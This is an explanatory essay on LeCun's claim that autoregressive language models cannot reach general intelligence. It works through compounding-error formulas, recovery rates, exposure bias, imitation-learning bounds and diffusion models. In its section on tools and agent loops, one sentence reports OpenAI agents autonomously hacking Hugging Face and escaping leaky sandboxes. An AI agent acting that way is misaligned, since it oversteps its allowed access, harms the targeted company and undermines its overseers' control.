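# Can autoregressive language models support general intelligence? Compounding errors and the grounding objection

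## How an autoregressive language model works and what is said against it

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that produces text one small unit at a time, with each unit depending on all the text before it. Most large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work this way. Researchers disagree about whether they can lead to general intelligence. The best-known critic is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who said at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that the technology is not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He holds that small errors accumulate over a long output, and that text contains too little of the world to learn from. Both claims depend on details of how the models work.

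### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of about 262,000 for one recent model. Given a stretch of text, the network estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

These guesses together fix the probability of any whole text. For a sequence of n tokens,

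p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". This is the autoregressive factorisation. Take the sentence "The kettle is hot." and suppose that each word, and the full stop, is one token. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
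| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The kettle | is | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| The kettle is | hot | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| The kettle is hot | . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.0000005, or one in two million. That is small because there are so many other things one could write.

Any probability distribution over sequences can be factorised into the probability of each token given the tokens before it, so this factorisation does not by itself prevent a model from producing any particular text. A real model falls short because its estimates of these probabilities are wrong, perhaps because the network can do too little computation before each token.

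Training uses the last column of the table. The loss, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. For the kettle sentence that is about 2.90. An optimiser then slightly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. If the probability of "hot" rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the average would drop to about 2.76. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can repeat the step over trillions of tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, point out that minimising this loss amounts to bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data. Training therefore rewards the model for matching what people write, whether or not it is true.

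To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. After "The kettle is" it might draw "hot", "on" or "boiling". A setting called temperature shifts the odds towards or away from the most likely tokens. In this basic procedure, the model cannot change a token once it has been drawn, though it can add a correction later in the text. Generation also differs from training because the earlier tokens are the model's own rather than a human writer's.

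### What current systems add

Developers today first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes the common version, in which the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the system adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it instead of having people rate it. The score applies to the output as a whole. After much of this training, a model is no longer simply a predictor of the next token in human documents, although it still writes token by token.

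Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. One complaint in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024), is that autoregressive language models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. This is true for a single token, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs its network 10,000 times before it begins its answer, each time with the earlier reasoning as input.

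Tools and agent loops connect the model to other software. A surrounding program looks for commands in the model's output, such as a web search or code to run, carries them out, appends the results to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done. Some of the text the model conditions on therefore comes from outside, such as an error message from a failed test. LeCun's 2024 slides list tool use among the things LLMs are not good for, which now looks wrong. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, mentions that OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun commented that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky.

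The last addition is image and video input. A separate network called an encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, the same kind of number lists that the model uses to represent words. These vectors are placed in the sequence with the text. DiffusionGemma, for example, has a vision encoder with 550 million parameters. "Language model" is now a loose name for such systems.

Accounts of what these systems can do that date from 2023 are out of date. As of December 2026, leading models often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have proved mathematical statements that had been open problems.

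LeCun uses "pure LLM" for a language model without search. He no longer considers a system a pure LLM if it generates many candidate sequences and uses a separate network to pick the best. The distinction is reasonable, but if critics credit every success to the additions, no result could count against their view. Defenders would have the same problem if they counted any system containing a language model as an autoregressive language model. It seems better to define "autoregressive" by how the network generates output. A network is autoregressive if it produces its output one token at a time, each conditioned on those before, regardless of its training or the software around it. One can then ask which criticism each addition addresses.

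### LeCun's two arguments

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. His best-known contribution is the convolutional neural network, which powers much of modern computer vision, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He is a professor at New York University. In 2013 he joined Facebook to set up its AI research laboratory, according to the news site Observer, and later became chief AI scientist of Meta, Facebook's parent company. He left in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up pursuing a different design.

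He argues that if every token has some probability e of leading the text outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1−e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with length. He also argues that a four-year-old has taken in far more information through the eyes than a language model gets from all its text, and that most human knowledge was never verbal.

On the slide with the first argument, LeCun concludes that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", and he was still presenting that conclusion at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land. Another critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has argued for over a decade that statistical prediction reproduces the patterns of language without an understanding of causes or logic, as The Decoder notes in its account of a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist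 at Google DeepMind. Brown defended the models in that debate. He compared next-token prediction to biological evolution, where a simple rule applied at enormous scale produced complex organisms, and he pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data.

### Generation, objective and data

The criticisms have three different targets, and speakers on both sides tend to confuse them. The first is generation, in which the model produces one token at a time and cannot take it back. The second is the training objective, which is to predict the next token. The third is the data, which for a text-only model consists of what people have written down. The argument from errors concerns generation, and the argument from bandwidth concerns data.

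LeCun also objects to the training objective. He says in the conversation with Manyika that predicting the next word is manageable because the number of possible words is finite and a model can give each a probability. But nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video. He wants models to predict an abstract summary of what comes next and leave out the unpredictable detail.

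These three features need not occur together. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes two base models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, that take no text. A tokenizer compresses video into a sequence of codes from a vocabulary of 64,000. A transformer, the network design that most language models use, then learns to predict each code from the previous ones. The loss is the same as in the kettle example, with video codes in place of words. In the first stage of training, the model receives one frame and predicts the next 16.

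Objections about text do not apply to such a model. The argument from errors still does, because the model generates in sequence, and so does LeCun's objection to the training objective. He says that attempts to "tokenize the world" do not work very well. Tokens can also represent things other than images. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) puts 256 tokens for robot actions into the same vocabulary as its visual tokens, so that the model can predict the next frames given what the robot does. The training data can also change partway through. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) takes an existing language model and continues training it on video without captions. At each position, the model predicts the next piece of the picture as a vector of visual features.

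Text diffusion models depart from the standard design by dropping the left-to-right order. Nie and colleagues trained one, LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens of text and code. During training they hid a random share of the tokens in each passage, anywhere from almost none to almost all, and the network learned to fill in the gaps. To write an answer, LLaDA starts from a row of blanks and predicts all the tokens at once. In one of its generation modes, it then keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest and predicts those again. LLaDA performed roughly as well as Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size trained on over six times as much data. It scored 65.9% against Llama's 65.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only 49.8% against 57.6% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

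LLaDA therefore avoids the objection to writing one token at a time, but the objection to text as data still applies in full. It is less clear whether LLaDA avoids the objection to the training objective. Filling in blanks is not strictly next-token prediction, but *DUEL* (2026) explains that the training loss of a masked diffusion model is known to equal the next-token loss averaged over random orders of revealing the tokens. The title of *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) makes the same point. The model is still trained to guess missing pieces of human text from the pieces around them, though in a different order.

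Engineers can also convert a trained autoregressive model into a diffusion model. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) treat an ordinary autoregressive model as a diffusion model that works on blocks of one token. They enlarged the blocks in stages to 4,096 tokens, then shrank them for speed, in models with up to 100 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma began as the autoregressive model Gemma 4, and converting it took less than a tenth of the original training budget. It refines 256 tokens at a time but can still generate text token by token.

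The conversion made the model much faster and somewhat worse. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recommend the autoregressive original wherever quality matters most. If sequential generation were the main limit on language models, we might expect removing it to make them clearly more capable, but so far it has not. This is fairly weak evidence, because the converted models inherit nearly everything from the autoregressive originals and far less work has gone into diffusion.

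### What "general intelligence" means

Whether any of these designs can support general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" means, and LeCun rejects the term. He tells Manyika that human intelligence is specialised for what helped our species survive, and gives as evidence that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops this point against the usual definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some definitions require the versatility of a well-educated adult, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider too narrow to be called "general". Others require success across all computable environments, which no system with finite resources could achieve. They would rather measure how fast a system learns new tasks that matter, including tasks beyond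 human ability.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

This quarrel matters little to whether language models can reach general intelligence. LeCun says that people really mean human-level AI when they say AGI, and he has no doubt that machines will reach it some day, but he disputes the route. A workable definition of general intelligence is therefore human-level breadth, meaning the ability to do nearly everything that people can do, or to learn it about as readily, including in unfamiliar situations and in the physical world. The definition has to include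 physical tasks. Hassabis's covers only "cognitive" tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to clear a dinner table, which is one of LeCun's standard examples of what machines still cannot do.

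## The argument that errors compound with every token

LeCun presented the argument from errors in March 2023, at a public debate at New York University. The announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, listed him on the "yes" side. The debate was about grounding, which may be one reason people often conflate this argument with the grounding objection. Afterwards he shared his slides on Twitter and summarised the argument in a few posts, which are preserved in a page of Japanese notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*.

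Imagine all the texts a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. A small part of the tree contains the correct answers. LeCun's e is the chance that a token leaves that part. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e) · (1 − e), and so on, which gives his formula for n tokens:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

He accepts in his posts that more training can make e smaller, and that reinforcement learning from human ratings may too. But he says that neither removes the exponential decline, and that the only solution is a non-autoregressive model as fluent as today's models.

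The argument has barely changed since. LeCun's slides at the University of Washington in January 2024 and at Harvard two months later have identical wording, including the verdict "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)". He has added one qualification, that the argument assumes errors are independent. He called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", as PPC Land reported, but the verdict was the same.

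Many people credit the formula to LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calls that paper the most-cited statement of the argument. LeCun's paper proposes a design for machines that plan with a world model, but the formula does not seem to be in it, so the 2023 debate is a safer reference.

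### How fast the probability falls

A convenient measure is the half-life, the length at which an answer has a 50% chance of being correct. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ = ½ and taking logarithms gives

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ ln 2 / e

The approximation works because −ln(1 − e) is very close to e when e is small. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, an error rate of 1% gives a half-life of about 69 tokens, the length of a short paragraph.

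| e | Half-life (tokens) | P(correct), 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.000069% | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

To have an even chance of producing a million tokens without a fatal error, a model could average only one such error in about 1.4 million tokens. That sounds hopeless if e is like a rate of typing mistakes, but it is less clear if e counts only errors that ruin the answer and that the model never repairs.

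The formula is also compatible with completing a task of any finite length, provided that e is small enough. Halving e doubles the half-life, so if developers kept halving e at regular intervals, the length that models could manage would grow exponentially.

LeCun also infers on his slide that these models cannot be made factual or non-toxic. Compounding cannot be the whole reason, because a model can get even a one-word answer wrong, such as the capital of Australia, with no earlier error to compound.

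### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, that the model never recovers from one, and that any token can ruin the answer.

Independence, the assumption LeCun flags, matters less than one might think. Let h₁ be the chance that the first token leaves the correct part of the tree, h₂ the chance that the second does if the first did not, and so on. These are hazard rates, the chance of failing now given success so far. Then

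P(correct) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

holds exactly, however the errors are correlated. If e is the hazard rate, the formula needs e to be constant but does not need independence.

If e is instead the average share of wrong tokens, the independence assumption matters a great deal, and dropping it can greatly raise the predicted share of correct answers. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is wrong in every token and the other 99 are perfect. The average error rate is 1% per token, yet 99% of answers are correct at any length. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which applies the formula to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, argues instead that assuming independence is optimistic because an error may make the next step harder. This looks like a mistake, because the paper is estimating the chance of a fully correct solution, and errors after the first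 cannot reduce that chance any further.

The more important assumption is that the failure rate is constant. It could rise with length, for instance because small, harmless slips make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this, in which the failure rate at step t is the initial rate multiplied by (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where c sets how strongly earlier errors raise the rate. With an initial rate of 0.1% and c = 0.01, the failure rate at step 500 would be about 14%. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit c to any data.

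There is some evidence that real models behave like this. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) looked at how models such as Mistral-7B multiply numbers without writing out the steps. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so it should be easy to get right, even after mistakes in earlier digits. But the models often got it wrong, and they did better when the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits. One explanation in the paper is that after a model writes something wrong, it continues with the kind of text that follows a wrong answer.

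The hazard could also fall as a text gets longer, because the earlier text narrows down what can sensibly come next. Suppose the hazard at token t is 10% divided by t. The chance of a correct text then shrinks roughly as n to the power −0.1, and is still about 24% at a million tokens. If the hazard fell in proportion to 1/t², the chance would level off. LeCun's conclusion requires a hazard that stays above some fixed level however long the text gets, and the slide gives no reason to expect that.

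### If only some tokens matter

Many tokens in an answer can be changed without making it wrong. Writing "big" where a reference answer has "large", for example, usually makes the answer no worse. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) accounts for this by measuring how far a text has drifted from the target in meaning, so paraphrases count as no drift. Drift begins when the text can no longer be continued in a way that reaches the target meaning, and it then raises the error rate for later tokens.

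Even in a calculation, a model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer. In *Faith and Fate*, the paper that LeCun's slide cites in support, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had models multiply numbers while writing out each intermediate step. When they tested a model on products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training examples, 82.3% of its correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of the products, so these correct answers are hardly a sign of good reasoning.

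Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a replacement formula on this point. They divide the n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They suggest that e_non, the error rate for ordinary tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates, so reliability depends almost entirely on k. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. They assume that k grows more slowly than n, since even a book depends on a limited number of important decisions.

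The conclusion depends heavily on how k grows. In the table below, e_key is 1%, e_non is zero, and the constants are invented for illustration.

| Number of key tokens | P(correct), 10,000 tokens | P(correct), 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 0.01% | effectively 0 |
| square root of n | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10 · ln n | 40% | 25% |
| never more than 100 | 37% | 37% |

Only the first row is based on the measured 9%, and its decay is still exponential. The half-life is about eleven times longer than if every token were a key token, which is useful but does not refute LeCun. The rows with slower decay require k to grow more slowly than the text, and a share that stays at 9% is, if anything, evidence against that. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is a synthesis of other people's findings, that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one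 benchmark, and that they have not fitted the curves to data.

Another problem with the 9% figure is that it counts tokens that are hard to predict without distant context, which are not necessarily the tokens whose errors do damage. A minus sign may be easy to predict from the line above, but leaving it out still makes the answer wrong. Tokens probably do differ in importance, as the two-rate model assumes, but that model does not yet show how reliability changes with length.

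### If errors can be undone

LeCun's tree leaves it unclear what counts as an error. When Sawtell-Rickson gave a Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", the model added that this was not true and that he runs Facebook. Because the full text corrects the false claim, the word "Apple" may or may not count as leaving the tree of correct answers.

If the tree contains only texts without mistakes, "Apple" left it and cannot return, but the reader still ends up with the right information. If the tree contains every opening from which a good answer is still possible, "Apple" never left it. Then e is the rate of irreparable errors, which may be tiny for a model that can notice and correct its own mistakes. The argument needs the first definition for e to look large and the second for leaving the tree to ruin the answer.

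Sawtell-Rickson gives a single example of recovery, and in other runs the model simply made Zuckerberg the head of a different company. How much recovery helps depends on whether the model still makes errors it cannot recover from.

Suppose first that a model repairs a share s of its errors and the rest are fatal. The probability of success becomes

P(correct) = (1 − (1 − s)e)ⁿ

If e = 1% and nine out of ten errors are repaired, the half-life rises from 69 tokens to 693, but the decay is still exponential.

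Now suppose instead that no error is fatal. At each step a system that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a system that is off track returns with probability r. If pₜ is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₜ + r(1 − pₜ)

In the long run, the system leaves the correct state as often as it returns to it, so e · p = r · (1 − p), which gives p = r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the system is on track about 95% of the time. The probability gets close to that level within about 20 steps, after which length no longer matters. The 95% is the chance of being right at a given moment, such as when the system gives its answer, not the chance of having made no mistakes along the way.

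Dziri and colleagues derive the same expression, with c in place of r, as an upper limit on success in long calculations. They assume that c is much smaller than the error rate, because in their setting the system recovers only when a wrong intermediate value happens to lead to the right result. If c is 0.0001 and the error rate is 1%, the limit is about 1%. The same formula gives 95% when recovery is a skill rather than luck. The paper cited on LeCun's slide therefore shows that success goes close to zero if the system hardly ever corrects itself, not that success must go to zero.

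In an early reply to LeCun, a commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* made a simpler version of this point, calling him "trivially wrong" because inner monologue, an early name for chain of thought, works. A model can write down a wrong answer and then revise it to the right one, so the probability of error can go down as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that every extra token makes success less likely, but it doesn't show that models stay reliable over very long outputs. If one step in 100,000 causes damage that can't be undone, the probability of success still decays exponentially, with a half-life of about 69,000 steps. How often models recover from errors has to be measured, and verifiers such as proof checkers can raise the rate considerably.

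### Whether the problem is specific to autoregressive models

The derivation applies to anyone who must get n things right in a row, including a programmer writing 10,000 lines of code or a clerk copying out a ledger, because it doesn't depend on neural networks or tokens. People finish long projects because they reread, test and ask colleagues, not because their error rate per word is one in a million. Dziri and colleagues likewise note that their results hold for any high-performing estimator of a reasoning task, although they tested only transformers.

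Dropping the left-to-right order does not remove the problem either, because an answer of n tokens has n places for a mistake whether the model fills them in sequence or, like a diffusion model, all at once. Autoregression also does not force the per-token error rate e above zero, since the factorisation can represent any distribution over texts, including one that produces only correct answers.

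The compounding argument also applies to LeCun's own alternative. In his lecture at Brown University, he described a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. For planning several actions ahead, his Harvard slides show the same model being applied repeatedly. As Sawtell-Rickson points out, an imperfect world model will then drift further from reality with each step. LeCun's partial answer is hierarchical planning, in which higher levels predict further ahead in more abstract terms and so need fewer steps. His design also searches for a good sequence of actions before carrying any out. These are sensible ways to reduce the number of steps and catch errors early, but a language model can do something similar by writing an outline first, or by producing several drafts and picking one.

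Training by imitation is a more promising candidate for a special weakness. *Contra LeCun* reproduces a defence of LeCun by a commenter called Razied, who argues that each token a model samples takes it slightly further from the human text it learned from. After a mistake, the model continues as if the mistake were true and strays further. This mismatch between the training text and the model's own output is known as exposure bias. But Razied says the problem is "not coming from the autoregressive part", because a model that had seen enough mistakes followed by corrections would stay on course. Razied thought this unrealistic, since the necessary dataset would have to be many times bigger than the internet. Reinforcement learning weakens that objection because the model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes, so nobody has to write them by hand. Either way, this version of the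 argument concerns the training data and objective rather than token-by-token generation.

The same discussion contains a statistical version of the argument that does not use the word "correct". Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability under p of about exp(−n · H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy, or average surprise, per token. A typical text sampled from the model has a probability under p of about exp(−n · [D(q‖p) + H(q)]), where D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q differs from p. The commenter concludes that D(q‖p) + H(q) is always larger than H(p), so model text becomes exponentially less likely than human text as it gets longer.

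That step is wrong in general. Take a source that writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, with an entropy of 0.325. A model that always writes A has a divergence of 0.105 and an entropy of zero. Its texts are *more* probable under the source than the source's own typical texts, even though the model is a bad copy. A long text from an imperfect model does become easy to tell apart from a human one, but it can be recognisably non-human and still be true. *Contra LeCun* argues along these lines that what matters is whether the text makes sense.

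To establish that the problem is "not fixable", LeCun would have to show that irreparable errors occur at some minimum rate, that this minimum comes from generating one token at a time, and that it is too high for the tasks general intelligence requires. His slides and posts do not try to show any of this. Miranda suggests that it is more useful to compare autoregressive models with and without a verifier than to compare them with some other kind of model. That seems right, because LeCun's formula describes a model that never checks its output, and developers can add checks without a major redesign of the network.

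## Training on human text, running on the model's own output

Exposure bias, the mismatch between the human text a model learns from and its own output, could make LeCun's e grow as the output gets longer. During training, a bad guess raises the loss but doesn't affect the next prediction, which is still based on the human text. When the model generates text, an odd token stays in the prefix, so the model has to continue text unlike its training data and may make it even odder.

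Robotics researchers encountered the problem earlier in imitation learning, where a machine learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert faced. If a self-driving car learns this way from a careful driver, its training data includes no examples from the edge of the road. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning with human writers as the experts and tokens as the actions, so results about one apply to the other.

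### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the loss this drift can cause. Suppose a learner departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the situations the expert reaches, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. Over T steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If each mistake affected only its own step, the limit would be Tε.

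The square appears if the learner never gets back on track. A slip at the first step then spoils all T steps, a slip at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the expected cost as

Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹

where the powers of 1 − ε are the chance that no slip has happened yet. When Tε is small, this comes to about T²ε/2, because the average slip spoils half the run. With ε = 0.1%, the expected number of bad steps is roughly:

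| Steps | Each slip spoils one step | Each slip spoils five steps | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 368 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the damage in the last column.

The chance of a flawless run is the same in all three columns, (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is LeCun's formula. If there is only one right action at each step, a learner that hasn't slipped yet has seen only situations that the expert also reaches, so exposure bias cannot cause the first slip, but it makes later slips more likely. In the last column, the share of bad steps rises from 0.1% at the first step to about 10% at the hundredth. Exposure bias therefore matters mainly because it hinders recovery, which lowers r in the formula r/(e + r) for a system that can return to the right track.

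Some tasks do produce a total error of order T²ε. But *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, a learner could match the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. The bound describes how large the error can be at a given ε, but doesn't predict how large it will be.

### Letting the expert correct the learner

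Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, dealt with the problem by changing the training data. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a learner on an expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. DAgger adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the learner and repeats. Over time, the dataset comes to include the learner's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

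The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can steer the car back into its lane within five steps, u is about 5 and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

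Applying this to text requires someone to say how a flawed passage should continue. Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, avoids that requirement. It replaces some of the human tokens in the training prefix with the model's own guesses but keeps the next word of the original text as the target, even though that word may no longer fit. If the model has turned "The kettle is" into "The meeting is", training still rewards it for predicting "hot".

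### How much error accumulated in GPT-2

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured the effect in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue up to a maximum length of 512 tokens. Another GPT-2 model, which they had trained further on Wikipedia, stood in for the human writer, and a token's error was the gap between the two models' predictions. Their measure is

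excess error = (R − Tε) / Tε

where R is the total error over T tokens when the model continues its own text, and ε is its average error per token on human text. The excess is zero if the model does as well on its own prefixes as on human ones.

It was 61% when GPT-2 always picked the most likely token, 39% when it drew tokens according to its probabilities, and 25% when a higher temperature made the choices more varied. The network was the same in all three cases, so the size of the effect depends greatly on how a program picks tokens. Always picking the most likely token often made GPT-2 repeat the same sentence over and over.

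Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as nearly quadratic, which makes it sound larger than it was. An excess of 61% means the total error was 1.6 times what it would be without accumulation. In the theoretical worst case, the factor at 512 tokens would be 512. Using a GPT-2 model as a stand-in for a human writer is also a weakness, because the model is not a reliable guide to how a person would continue a garbled passage.

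Perplexity, the usual test score, is based on the average loss on human text. They also found that its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on human text, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. A developer who monitors only perplexity during training could therefore easily miss the drift.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these numbers are out of date. But researchers still use the measure, and *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found that exposure bias persisted in a multimodal model trained to imitate a larger one.

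### When imitation does not get worse with length

The quadratic bound suggested that plain imitation must suffer on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it need not, provided that training uses the logarithmic loss, the one from the kettle example. Adding up −ln(probability) over the tokens of a passage gives −ln of the probability of the whole passage. Minimising this loss therefore fits the model to whole passages as well as to single steps. For an expert who always takes one definite action, the guarantee is

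expected loss of score ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of models training could choose between, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and R is the highest possible score for a whole run. The length T does not appear in the formula.

The error can still depend on length through the other terms. R has to stay fixed, as when a proof earns one mark however long it is. If every step earns its own mark, R grows with T. The network must also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, or a longer task will require it to learn more. One of the models that training can choose from must match the expert exactly. Human writers do not always choose the same next word. For experts like these, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but it is still independent of length if R is fixed.

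These results are consistent with Ross and Bagnell's, which take the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead take the number of demonstrations as given and, for a deterministic expert, bound the probability that the model departs from the expert at least once during a run. If this probability stays the same as runs get longer, the average error per step must fall roughly in inverse proportion to length. The probability of success therefore does not decay as it would under LeCun's formula, which holds the per-step error e fixed. The theorem does not cover runs longer than the demonstrations.

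Foster and colleagues tested this by having neural networks imitate other networks on runs of 50 to 500 steps. With a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, performance did not get noticeably worse on longer runs. But a small transformer that had to close a series of brackets in the right order did worse on longer series, and writing a long proof is surely more like that task than like walking. They attribute the decline to the bracket task itself getting harder with length, and found that the expert network's weights also grew with length. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is fairly indirect.

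An exact match is the condition least likely to hold for language, because no network can be expected to represent everything people write. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without an exact match, next-token prediction can settle on a model whose distance from the target grows with sequence length, even when the same family contains a model that stays close. Every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth altogether for one simple class of models.

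Rohatgi and colleagues cite LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation. Their result partly supports his view, but it counts against the training objective rather than autoregression itself, because the better model that training fails to find is also autoregressive.

Even a network that could match its source will make some initial errors, because its training data are finite. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained GPT-2 models on a million sequences from an artificial language. Another GPT-2 model generated the sequences, so the researchers knew the true probability of each one. The trained models gave too little probability to genuine sequences and too much to garbled ones. More data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

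### Training on the model's own output

Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch directly, because the model generates every prefix it trains on. If an answer contains a mistake and still succeeds, training also reinforces the recovery. But a single score for a long answer gives little information about which tokens were good.

On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback. A small "student" model writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model supplies the probability it would have given to each token. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a common version minimises the average of ln(student's probability / teacher's probability) over texts the student wrote. This heavily penalises text to which the teacher gives low probability, but hardly penalises the student for never producing some of the text the teacher would write. The method resembles DAgger, with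 the teacher model as the expert.

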